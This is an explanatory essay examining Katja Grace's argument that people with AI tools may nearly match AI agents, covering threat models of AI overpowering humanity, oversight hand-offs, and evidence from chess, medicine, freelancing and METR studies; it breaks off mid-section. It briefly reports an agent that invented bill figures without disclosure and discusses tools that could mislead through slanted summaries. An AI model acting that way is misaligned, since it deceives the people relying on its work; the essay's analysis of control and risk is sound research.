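# Katja Grace's argument that people with AI tools may match AI agents

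## What does Grace argue?

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace suggests that AI agents may have only a small lead over people with equally advanced AI tools. This is one of the gaps she lists in the standard argument that superhuman AI threatens humanity's survival. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of the future's value. Grace runs AI Impacts, a research project on large questions about the future of AI. She published the essay on the project's site on 31 August 2022 and on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI risk post, on 14 October.

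### The case she is answering

Grace sets out the standard argument in three steps. First, if people build superhuman AI systems, any given one is likely to be goal-directed. Second, its goals will probably be so bad that a future that fulfilled them would be worth about as much to humans as an empty universe. Third, such systems would be able to overpower humanity. They might do it quickly, by inventing some destructive technology or improving themselves in a runaway cycle, or slowly, by accumulating money and influence until people no longer control much.

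Grace uses "superhuman" to mean somewhat more capable than the most capable human, not unlimited intelligence. "Goal-directed" means tending to bring about a particular outcome. A thermostat is weakly goal-directed. Grace imagines gradually improving one until it buys research, influences the culture and builds a mining empire, all to hold a room at 68 degrees. The device becomes dangerous somewhere along that scale, but people disagree about where.

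Humanity could also lose its future without dying out. In a 2021 interview with Filan, *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, Grace described a world in which AIs trade with people, grow rich and take over the universe. In this world, humans stay on one planet, a bit better off than now, until the sun kills them. If the AIs did nothing that humans value, she said, people would have lost basically all of the future's possible value.

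The comparison with tool-equipped people is one of nine objections Grace raises to the third step, the claim that AI would overpower humanity. It builds on the previous objection, that people owe their power mostly to what other people have learned, built and shared. An average American today can get drinks from across the oceans, while a genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water. Grace infers that an AI somewhat cleverer than a person should not be expected to outdo a whole society. She also expects that such an AI's work would mostly be sold on the market, as human work is, and would add to the knowledge and technology that people can use too.

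### Tools and agents

Tool AI does cognitive work when asked, but a person decides what to pursue and what to do next. Grace also uses the term "non-agentic machines". An AI agent receives an objective, then chooses and takes the steps towards it on its own.

A manager could use either tool AI or an AI agent to arrange a meeting. With tool AI, the manager asks which afternoons are free, picks one, asks for a draft invitation, reads it and sends it. If the guest declines, the manager works out what to try next. An AI agent told to arrange the meeting reads the calendar, contacts the guest and deals with any refusal itself. The two systems may do almost the same thinking. According to Grace, the agent adds high-level strategizing, which means looking at the objective and deciding what needs doing to achieve it.

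The line between AI tools and AI agents is blurry. AISafety.info's introductory text *AI may pursue goals* counts systems as tools even if they take broad directions and cleverly fill in the details, which makes them somewhat like what Grace calls agents. Her argument requires only a rough distinction between a person steering the work and a machine steering it.

### The argument step by step

Grace makes her case in a couple of paragraphs. Laid out as premises, it goes like this:

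1. Whether AI could overpower people depends on how much more competent it is than people.
2. What people can do depends on their tools, so "human level" rises as the tools improve.
3. The right comparison for an AI agent is therefore a person who has state-of-the-art AI and other tools.
4. People may continue to have access to tool versions of the capabilities that agents have.
5. If they do, agents need never have an overwhelmingly large lead on important tasks.
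6. The smaller the lead, the weaker the pressure for AI systems to gain power, and the slower and more preventable any loss of human control.

Grace uses art as an example. When she wrote, AI image generators had recently made people much quicker at producing pictures. She points out that an AI agent that made art would have been much faster than a human with the tools of 2015, but the same agent would perhaps be hardly faster than a human with the tools of late 2022.

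She had raised the idea a year earlier, when she and Filan discussed how much room there is above human ability. She agreed that an AI could probably add to the world's technology quickly, but noted that it would have to compete with people who have calculators and the best software. She found its advantage over those people "less clear".

Grace's choice to compare AI agents with people who have AI tools is hard to fault. If the worry is that AI will take power from people, the comparison should be with what people can do at the time, and they will have those tools. Her argument depends mainly on two other claims: that tools will keep up with agents, and that a small lead is much less dangerous than a large one. Alignment researchers, who work on giving AI systems the goals their makers intend, have disputed both.

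### The advantages she grants to agents

Grace does not think the gap is zero, and she names three reasons why an agent might beat a person with a tool.

People might have no tool equivalent to an AI agent. Perhaps training a system to a certain level of ability always produces an agent, even if nobody wanted one.

An agent can also fit every step to the final goal, whereas a tool that handles one part of a larger problem isn't given that goal. For example, if someone wants to get out of a contract but only asks a tool to summarize it, the tool will write a decent summary but may leave out the clause they need.

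A built-in skill is smoother to use than a separate tool. Someone who can multiply quickly in their head will do it more often, and with less fuss, than someone who has to get out a calculator. Grace expects this difference to persist.

She leaves open how much the first two matter and focuses on the smoothness of built-in skills. She guesses that people who are good at mental arithmetic make better rough estimates in daily life and buy cheaper groceries, but do not make materially better large financial choices. For a large choice it is worth fetching the calculator, and the delay is tiny compared with the time the decision takes anyway. The arithmetic supports this, since a minute's delay doubles the length of a one-minute task but adds less than 0.05% to a forty-hour week of work. So the gap between agents and people with tools could be wide for brief, fast, unimportant tasks and narrow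 for large ones.

The calculator example works best for a decision that needs the calculator once or twice. If a person had to choose each of ten thousand small steps in a large task, the delay would occur ten thousand times. The example also doesn't address the agent's knowledge of the final goal, which seems likely to matter more in a long project, where there are more steps to fit together.

Grace says that if she is right, agents would have substantial advantages in rapid interaction with humans and in strategic situations that change quickly. Tool AI would do most of the large, important, one-off tasks, such as advanced science.

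Grace claims only that a smaller gap between people with AI tools and AI agents makes the loss of control slower and easier to prevent entirely by other means. These include subsidizing human involvement or putting AI systems at a disadvantage in the economy, though someone would still have to take those measures. She does not argue that people might be better than AI systems.

### Trust

AI agents that are only mildly more competent than people with AI tools might still out-compete them, but more slowly. But Grace thinks agents have a serious handicap as employees, because nobody understands them well enough to be sure what their values are or how they will behave in a given case.

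Grace divides the handicap into two parts. An agent whose goals are slightly off does the job slightly less well, so it is worth less. Even an agent with perfect goals is a risk for an employer who cannot check them. An employer should therefore choose the agent only when its lead is larger than the expected cost of not being able to trust it. If the lead is small, the job often goes to people with less goal-directed systems, at least where trustworthiness matters. Grace acknowledges that employers may take the risk if the lead is huge, so her argument about trust depends on her argument about tools.

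Earlier in the essay, Grace doubts that the market will favor the most goal-directed systems possible. She observes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who try to advance the company in unforeseen ways.

Filan suggested to Grace in 2021 that relying on distrust might fail because a clever enough AI could trick people into trusting it. He compared the most competent humans with dogs, which are not very hard to fool. Grace granted that such trickery might work at some level of intelligence, but she doubted it would be trivially easy against humans, who talk to one another, change the rules when somebody finds a loophole, and actively try to stop those they distrust. She considers it an open quantitative question how smart a machine would have to be to overcome these defences.

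### What she has said since

Grace returned to the comparison in a 2023 interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*. She conceded a little more than she had in the essay, saying that a human with tools is "probably not as effective" as an agent with the same capabilities built into its head, because using systems outside oneself is often inefficient. She still found it unclear that the agents would have a huge advantage.

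By then Grace was thinking more about total cognitive labor than about one agent against one person. AI adds a giant new supply of this labor, and if more of it goes towards one outcome than another, the first will tend to win, other resources aside. On this view it matters how much computing power runs the agents and how much runs the tools, some of which could keep the agents in check. Even a misaligned agent, one whose goals differ from what people want, may have to spend most of its thinking on useful work so that people keep running it. One of the hosts asked whether things might then stay fine indefinitely as both sides improved. Grace said this was "not necessarily a long term solution", but that one need not insist on a permanent solution if another is likely to turn up in the next round.

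She also told Hear This Idea that using various tools to get what you want is more annoying than telling a system what you want and letting it do the job. In July 2024 she edited *How large are economic incentives for agentic AI over tool AI?*, a short entry on the wiki of her project, AI Impacts. The entry describes AI systems that seek to satisfy preferences as often more commercially desirable than tools. So she expects demand for agents, and her argument does not depend on people choosing not to build them.

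The most important revision came in September 2024, in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, a wiki page with Grace as its primary author. The page compares advanced AI with people who have state-of-the-art technology "including other AI systems, agentic or non-agentic". The argument therefore no longer requires tools to keep pace with agents, because people can use agents too, but it does require those agents to be reliably on the side of the people using them. The conclusion is also more cautious, saying only that it is not clear that AI's advantage on the relevant tasks is "knowably large". Grace and her co-authors direct the objection mainly at the scenario in which AI destroys humanity rapidly, and only "possibly" at the one in which it gains control gradually.

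*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a shorter list that Grace's project AI Impacts produced that August, includes three selected counterarguments to the danger from agents. The comparison is not among them. A related point appears under another heading, that people do not generally seem to lose power by owning software far superior to them, even when it makes many "decisions" in carrying out their will.

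Even so, Grace concluded in 2022 that enough of the uncertainties might turn out badly for existential risk from AI to be a reasonable concern, though she did not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely. Late that year she told van der Merwe and Stafforini of the newsletter *Future Matters* that she put the chance of doom from AI at 7%, which she reached by estimating the separate parts of the argument and combining them. In 2023 she gave a figure of 19% on the podcast Hear This Idea and thought her estimate might have risen since. In May 2026 she recommended a podcast version of her case for the risk in *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes*.

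Grace complained to van der Merwe and Stafforini that almost every part of the standard argument needs to be more quantitative. Her objection to the argument does too, because she never estimates the gap between an agent and a person with tools, or how small it would have to be for people to stay in control.

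## How large would an agent's advantage be?

Critics who expect agents to have a large advantage argue that a person directing a tool slows it down, and may also direct it worse than the machine would direct itself. Much of this argument came up years before Grace wrote, in a dispute over whether developers should build tools instead of agents.

### The older dispute over tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that the Singularity Institute was neglecting the difference between tools and agents. The institute researched AI risk and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, displays the best one, and lets the driver take it or ask for another.

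Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs with two steps. Both first calculate which action would maximize some parameter, given the data. A tool then summarizes the calculation for a person, including the likely intermediate results and the other good options, while an agent carries out the action. Programmers can build the tool version wherever they can separate the two steps, and Karnofsky thought this "ought to be our default picture" of how highly general AI would work. If he was right, programmers could build the equivalent tool that Grace's argument relies on, because it would make the same calculation as the agent and differ only in the last step.

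Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, disagreed. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, a later look at the dispute, cites two of his points: tool AI is not trivial to build, and it is not obvious that developers should or will build advanced AI that way. Stuart Armstrong, another researcher on AI risk, saw a problem in the second step because the summary might leave out the drawback people would care about most, or present the plan in the most attractive light.

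The most detailed reply came from the independent essayist Gwern in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argues that agents will beat tools at both acting and thinking. To prove that agents can't do worse, he points out that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it can match any tool, and it can do better where action helps. He adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is useless. Grace can accept all of this, because the proof shows only that the gap is at least zero, and she already grants that it is above zero.

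Gwern's argument about learning is a more serious objection to Grace's. A system that chooses its own data can learn faster than one that doesn't. For example, a medical trial whose results are checked as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed design would need. But many of the choices that Gwern counts as actions happen inside the system, such as which part of an input to concentrate on, how long to compute, or which examples to train on. A system that makes all those choices can still give its answer to a person who decides what to do next, which makes it a tool in Grace's sense. Only the choices that affect the outside world, such as running the next experiment, have to go through a person or an agent.

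In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a case that supports Grace's argument. He pictured advanced AI as a large collection of services, each of which does a bounded task. Some services would develop new ones, so AI research could speed up enormously without any single system pursuing a long-term goal of its own. People would then have a tool for nearly everything. But someone or something has to connect the services. If people do it, they may slow everything down, and if an AI system does it in pursuit of an objective, that system is an agent.

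### Amdahl's law

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, disagreed with Grace's comparison because of his intuitions about Amdahl's law, and he referred readers to Gwern for the argument. The law comes from computing. If a share *p* of a job's time goes on work that becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes *S* times faster, where

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

However large *s* becomes, *S* never exceeds 1 / (1 − p), because the rest of the job takes as long as before. Gwern applies this to high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the program can at most double the speed of the decision.

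Two invented projects show how much an agent's advantage depends on the kind of work. Each takes a person 100 hours without AI. Project A consists of 90 hours of thinking that a tool could do and 10 hours of human direction (deciding what to do next). Project B consists of 80 hours of experiments that can't be sped up, 18 hours of thinking and 2 hours of direction. A tool speeds up only the thinking, while an agent speeds up both the thinking and the direction by the same factor.

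| Speed-up | A: person with tool | A: agent | B: person with tool | B: agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 19 hours | 10 hours | 83.8 hours | 82 hours |
| 100-fold | 10.9 hours | 1 hour | 82.2 hours | 80.2 hours |
| 1,000-fold | 10.1 hours | 0.1 hours | 82 hours | 80 hours |

In project A, the agent is about twice as fast as the person at the first level of technology, eleven times as fast at the second and a hundred times as fast at the third. This is a problem for Grace's argument, which relies on tools improving along with agents, because the agent's lead grows even though the tools improve too. Her argument depends on the important projects being like project B, where the agent's lead stays at about 2.5% or less however good the AI becomes.

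The ratio matters when there is a long queue of projects like project A, or when two sides are racing through such a queue. A company that could finish a hundred product designs while its rival finished one would have an enormous advantage. For a single project, the number of hours saved can be a better measure. In project A, the agent saves 9 hours at the first level and just under 10 at the third, so the better technology adds less than an hour to its lead.

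The agent may also be unable to save some of the 10 hours. Part of directing a project is finding out what one wants, and an agent that works for someone has to wait while that person does this. If this takes 5 of the 10 hours, the agent needs 5.95 hours in the 100-fold case, which makes it less than twice as fast as the person with the tool, rather than eleven times as fast. This helps Grace's argument only if the agent is working for someone, because an agent with its own goals would not have to wait.

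Amdahl's law also assumes that the project stays the same size. People who get faster machines usually take on bigger problems, which computer scientists call Gustafson's law. If the person in project A used the 100-fold tool to take on 9,000 hours of thinking, with the same 10 hours of direction, the project would take 100 hours. The agent would need 90.1. The agent's lead almost vanishes because the person's 10 hours of direction are now only a tenth of the total.

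That works only if the hours of direction don't grow with the project. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang 2026) offers a simple model in which they do. A task consists of many small decisions, and some fraction of them are novel, meaning that the AI's existing knowledge doesn't cover them. Those decisions require human judgment, so they limit how much AI can speed up the task, as the serial part of a program does in Amdahl's law. Liang also assumes that the work of specifying the task, checking the results and correcting mistakes grows with the size of the task. As a result, the model has no smooth regime in which human effort grows more slowly than the task. On those assumptions, the larger version of project A needs 1,000 hours of direction, and the person takes 1,090 hours while the agent takes 100.

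The result follows from the assumptions, and how human effort actually grows is an empirical question. Liang's bottleneck may also hurt the agent as well as the person, because an agent that carries on without asking has to guess when a decision requires knowledge the AI lacks.

Testing a drug is like B, since patients take the same time to recover whoever is in charge. Proving theorems and writing software are much closer to A. Grace's example of work that might stay with tools is advanced science, which includes both kinds of project. In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, Gwern considers a room in which a person could live through extra time while little passed outside. He finds surprisingly few uses for it, and thinks it would do little for science, partly because of Amdahl's law. But he thinks most of the drawbacks either wouldn't apply to an AI or could be overcome by one,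 so an AI could make good use of extra speed.

One reply to Grace on LessWrong argues that progress would not "wait" for biological brains that reason a hundred times more slowly than machines. That is true of project A, but in project B everybody has to wait for the experiments, and the person can do their two hours of thinking in the meantime, which removes even the 2.5%. The reply also points out that trends such as the steady improvement of computer chips depend on how fast engineers think, but these trends depend on building factories too.

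### Counting the hand-offs

Amdahl's law also applies to Grace's calculator example. Fetching the calculator once for a large decision adds almost no delay. But if a project passes from tool to person and back 10,000 times, and each hand-off takes a minute, the delays total 167 hours, or more than four working weeks.

The number of hand-offs therefore matters more than the size of the task. Hand-offs add five minutes to a two-year study with five decision points, but more than three hours to a negotiation conducted in 200 short messages, which could be most of the time available. Large tasks often contain many small decisions, so Grace's distinction between small, quick tasks and large, important ones doesn't quite separate the tasks where an agent has a large advantage from those where it doesn't.

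A minute may be too low an estimate, because a person has to understand a step before approving it, and reading a few hundred lines of code properly takes much longer than that. People also go home, so a tool that finishes a step at six in the evening may not get its next instruction for fifteen hours.

Consulting the person less often would shorten the delay, but they would then oversee fewer of the steps. With 100 hand-offs instead of 10,000, the delay falls to under two hours. The system then makes the other 9,900 choices itself, which brings it closer to being an agent, though the boundary isn't sharp. How much control the person loses depends on which decisions they keep. Someone who approves the plan, the budget and anything irreversible might lose very little by leaving the rest to the system, but they might lose a great deal in a field where a harmful plan could be carried out through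 small steps.

### Would an agent make better choices?

Better judgment might give an agent a larger advantage than speed. Suppose an agent in project B chose its experiments so well that it needed only half of them. It would finish in 40.2 hours, while the person with the tool would still take 82.2, a larger gap than a thousand-fold difference in speed could produce.

Richard Korzekwa, who has also worked at AI Impacts, gives the example of a child who wants a cake. The child does better by asking for a cake than by dictating the steps, because a capable helper can think of ways to get one that the child wouldn't. Similarly, a person who directs a far more capable tool one step at a time will ask the wrong questions, even though the tool answers them very well.

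However, the child could also ask the tool how to get a cake. Karnofsky's tool would answer by searching for the best action and then describing it. Grace grants agents an advantage for knowing the final goal, but much of it disappears if people tell their tools the goal. Someone who says they want to get out of a contract, rather than only asking for a summary, will probably hear about the right clause. Similarly, the person in project B could ask which experiments to run and halve the 80 hours too.

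The remaining difficulty is carrying out somebody else's plan. If the oven breaks, the child has to notice that this matters, report it and ask again. Each surprise requires another hand-off, and a person who doesn't understand the plan may not recognize a surprise. I expect this to matter little for a cake but a lot for a plan with hundreds of interdependent parts.

*Tools want to become agents*, a short post that grew out of a discussion with the researcher Daniel Dewey, takes the idea further. If a person asks a tool for the best plan that their money, energy and social power allow, the plan would probably use the AI as an agent, because the AI is the most effective resource they have. The person can refuse, or can ask for the best plan that doesn't do this. How much worse that plan would be is the point in dispute, and the argument assumes that the AI is "uniquely effective".

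Nate Soares of MIRI answered Grace's whole essay in a few lines on Twitter. He granted that narrow systems that don't optimize for anything can exist, but said that they won't matter. That is too strong as a general claim. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is narrow, and biologists make every decision about what to do next. Its developers won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Soares more likely meant that such systems won't decide who controls the future. That could be true, but his reply was too brief to include a reason.

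He did give a reason to think that intelligence could still unlock great powers. He thinks ribosomes, the parts of a cell that assemble proteins, show that some "superpowers" are limited only by thought. Nature already has machinery that builds things molecule by molecule, and anyone who understood it well enough could put it to new uses. If thought is all that is missing, the work is like project A, and a fast agent could be far ahead before people with tools had agreed on what to try. If finding out which designs function also takes years in the laboratory, the work is more like project B.

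### Does an equivalent tool exist?

All these comparisons assume that the person has a tool as capable as the agent, though Grace allowed that there might not be one.

Companies now commonly sell a single model as both a tool and an agent, which supports Grace's argument in one respect. Anthropic's Claude, for example, answers questions in a chat window, and in the company's coding product it edits files, runs programs and chooses its own next steps. Both forms use the same underlying model, so the tool has as much knowledge as the agent and doesn't come out years later.

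Gwern expected tools to fall behind agents because agents learn from acting. On a rival view, most of an AI system's ability comes from training a huge model to predict a fixed collection of data, and the part that makes the system an agent is a small addition. Since 2024 developers have relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and the training strengthens whatever earns a reward. This has made models much better at mathematics and programming, which is some evidence for Gwern's view. But the improved models also answer questions in chat windows, so the agents' training has improved tools too.

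Karnofsky saw no reason to expect trickery from a tool, because a tool, like Google Maps, had no goal of its own. But a chat assistant may come from the same training as an agent. Taking away its ability to act removes Karnofsky's second step, but any goals the model picked up in training are still there when it makes recommendations. Gwern raised a version of this worry. A capable tool needs some way to search for plans, and that search could find dangerous strategies even if nobody had built an agent. He thought the problem was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model trained only to predict text, could play the part of an agent.

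Because the same model serves as both tool and agent, people have tools that keep up with agents, which supports Grace on capability. But it also undermines her argument on safety, because these tools are not clearly non-agentic, and people's ability to compete with a misaligned agent may depend on advice from a closely related model.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is trying to build a system without this weakness. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", which would explain the world but not act in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system would not be trained to imitate people or please them, because Bengio's group thinks either kind of training can give a system goals. That June he launched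 a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

The 2025 proposal is a design and a research plan, so it can't show whether a non-agentic system would be as capable as an agent. If such a system were as capable, Grace would have the tool her argument originally required. Its user would still have to direct the work and deal with the hand-offs, so an agent would still have an advantage in projects like A.

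Bengio's group also suggests using Scientist AI as a guardrail that would estimate the chance that an agent's next action will do harm and block the action if the chance is too high. It could check even 10,000 actions at machine speed, so using agents safely would slow people down much less. But the agent, rather than the person, would then choose the steps.

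## Do people still add anything to a capable AI?

Jaime Sevilla, who directs the research group Epoch AI, replied to Grace that he doubted people working with AI would have any advantage over AI working alone. Jeff Rose, another reader, wrote that in chess, about two decades after computers first beat the best human player, adding a person no longer gave any advantage over using the computer alone. He thought people were likely to make the results worse.

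Experiments can test both claims. But Grace could accept that people add nothing, because her argument only requires people with tools to do nearly as well as agents. Her argument is weaker if people make the results worse, slow the work down a lot or make it much more expensive.

A fair test would give the same task to a skilled person using a model as a tool and to the same model running by itself as an agent. Judges who didn't know which was which would score the results, and the researchers would record the time and cost. Most studies leave out at least one of these elements, often the skilled person or the use of the same model for both. Chess comes fairly close, because a chess program can either advise a player or play by itself.

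### Chess

In June 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-ranked player, played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match of what he called "advanced chess". Each player could consult a computer during the game. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. Kasparov said the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

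In 2005 an online "freestyle" chess tournament let people and computers enter in any combination. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Cramton and Stephen were weak players but very good at deciding which engine to consult and which positions to examine further. At that time, a person who directed the tools well could beat the tools alone.

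The advantage then shrank. In a 2014 freestyle event, teams of people and computers won 53 games and engines playing alone won 42. People therefore kept helping for at least 17 years after IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. In 2017 an engine called Zor won a similar tournament, the Ultimate Challenge, and the best team with a human in it came third. These events weren't controlled experiments, since the entrants used different engines and hardware, and third place doesn't prove that the human made the team worse.

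Rose also mentioned AlphaZero, a program that Google DeepMind trained by having it play against itself. In 2017 it played 100 games against Stockfish, one of the best conventional engines, winning 28 and losing none. That match compared two machines, so it shows the value of better AI but not whether adding a person makes a machine play worse. Rose used it to argue that Grace's claim could hold only if the people's machines were also AI, which is what Grace meant.

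A chess player who plays every move an engine suggests does as well as the engine, given enough time on the clock. People do worse when they wrongly overrule it or move too slowly. In a slow game they can match it, as Grace's argument requires, but only by letting it make every decision.

Chess may also be a poor guide to other work. Both sides agree on what counts as winning, the rules never change, and the engine has all the information about the position that the person has. An employee often knows things that nobody has written down, such as what a client really wants. Top-level chess also leaves little room for improvement. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines, nearly all the games in recent world championship finals have ended in draws. If best play leads to a draw, even a brilliant human contribution would not show up in the results.

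### Controlled experiments

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, with 370 effect sizes. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, but 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone.

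The average combines two opposite effects. Where the AI alone was better than the people, adding people made the result worse by 0.54 standard deviations. Where the people were better, adding the AI improved on their result by 0.46 standard deviations. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. In another on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and her colleagues suggested that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

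This seems to count against Grace's argument, which concerns AI that is better than people. But most of the experiments covered decisions, such as choosing a diagnosis or classifying a picture, and in those the combination did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did 0.19 better. That gain wasn't reliably different from zero, and only about a tenth of the effect sizes came from creation tasks, though the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Grace's important projects are mostly closer to creation. The experiments also date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few of them used anything like a current model. Many gave people a single recommendation to accept or reject, with no way to ask the AI to explain itself or try again, as users of a chat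 assistant can.

Two later experiments in medicine let people converse with the model. In 2025 Ethan Goh and colleagues reported on 92 doctors who worked through written cases and decided how to treat the patients. Doctors who had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors with only the usual reference works, and took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone scored about the same as the doctors who used it, though the results were too uncertain to rule out a difference of several points either way, and it took none of the doctors' time. This comparison is close to the fair test, because the doctors were skilled and used the same model they were compared with.

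Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford found a much larger gap when the users were members of the public. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. The language models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the descriptions directly. People who consulted the same models identified one in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than a group who used their usual methods, such as a search engine. Users often left out important symptoms or failed to pick the right suggestion from the model's reply.

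The comparison favors the models in one respect, because they got the full written description while the users had to describe the problem in their own words. A real patient has to do that whether the system is a tool or an agent. But the experiment does show that people don't automatically gain a tool's ability by using it. Grace's premise that "human level" rises as the tools improve depends on people being able to use them well.

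### Freelancers and agents

Ordinary office work is closer than diagnosis to what Grace had in mind. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford compared 48 qualified freelancers with four agent systems on 16 tasks, including analyzing data, writing code and designing a logo. They hired three freelancers for each task. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, a commercial system called Manus, and two versions of the open-source OpenHands.

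The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the people's, but the agents took 88.3% less time on the tasks that both completed. Freelancers charged $24.79 per task on average, while the two OpenHands agents cost $0.94 and $2.39. Some of the agents' failures would be hard to notice from the finished work. One agent that couldn't read photographed bills made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it.

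The freelancers could use AI, but only 24.5% of their workflows involved any. The main comparison is therefore mostly between agents and people without AI, which is the comparison Grace rejects. People who used AI for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than people without it, while those who handed it the whole task were 17.7% slower because they had to check and repair the result. These figures come from a small sample. Only about a dozen of the 48 workflows involved AI, and three quarters of those used it only for particular steps, which leaves about three in which AI was given the whole task. The people who handed over the whole task also tended to be less expert.

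The study's best-known number, a 68.7% gain from combining people and agents, comes from data-analysis work that Manus had failed because it couldn't find the right files. Wang and her colleagues report that after a person found the files, Manus completed the analysis 68.7% faster than a worker who did it alone. The number compares the agent's speed with a person's on one part of the job. It isn't an average over the 16 tasks, and it doesn't compare the team with a successful agent, because Manus had failed on its own. Harvey (2025), in *AI Agents vs Human Workers*, presents the number too broadly, as what a hybrid approach achieved while keeping quality at the human level.

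The example still shows that a person can greatly help an AI system by getting it past an obstacle that is trivial for people. This kind of help is needed only until agents can overcome the obstacle themselves, in this case by finding the files, and agents have improved enormously since 2025.

### Long tasks

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, measures their improvement by the length of the tasks they complete. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the horizon had reached as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and was doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization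 tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested.

It matters a lot for Grace's argument whether those people had AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which describes an earlier set of tasks, says the testers generally got the same instructions and "affordances" as the agents, but doesn't specify whether they could use an AI assistant. The testers were professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. The results would be much stronger evidence that the person adds little if the people the agents beat had AI, because Grace had already set aside people without it as the wrong comparison.

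The horizon doesn't show how large the gap is in either case, because it measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent or a well-equipped person now takes. A task that takes an unaided person 27 hours may take the same person three hours with a good tool. METR's testers also had little background on each task, like new employees, so someone who knew the project would probably have been faster.

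METR has separately measured how much people gain from better models. In the pilot experiment in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly gave participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

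This supports one part of Grace's argument, that people become more capable as their tools do. Both groups were people using AI, so the 1.8 is the difference between two generations of tools, not an AI agent's lead over people with AI. If Fable 5 alone could reach the same result in an hour, that lead would be large despite the improvement in people's results.

Agents may also do worse on ordinary work than on METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on benchmark scores with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the forecasts implied task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real research is messier than a test with a clear goal, but part of the difference could come from Naam's use of estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores.

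Models have more trouble when answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A person who supplies this kind of judgment may still improve on a very capable AI, but neither result comes from a person and a model working together.

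### Who chooses the question?

Research depends on judgment of this kind, above all in choosing what to study. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI-designed studies with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. A political scientist who chose the question and left the design to the AI might do better than either alone. Hall and Myers also cite a broader analysis, according to which AI already has better taste in experiments than human experts, so the human advantage may be temporary or limited to some fields.

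Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) describes a similar division in a study of 900 AI agents organized into 35 laboratories. The agents produced rigorous research, but it was less novel than human work, and they still needed human guidance.

Working scientists often divide the job this way too. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. When developing a specific research question, the scientists typically supplied the idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it, but when looking for a direction, they often asked the AI to propose one. They followed up on its output after about a third of requests, and more often when the request required greater expertise. Grace expected scientists to use tool AI this way, but the study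 doesn't show whether an agent would have done better without them.

### Three results in mathematics

Grace expected AI tools, not agents, to do most advanced science. Three mathematical results from autumn 2026 are good tests of this, because computers can verify the proofs and AI did much of the work.

The best-known example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November. He had guided the approach, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

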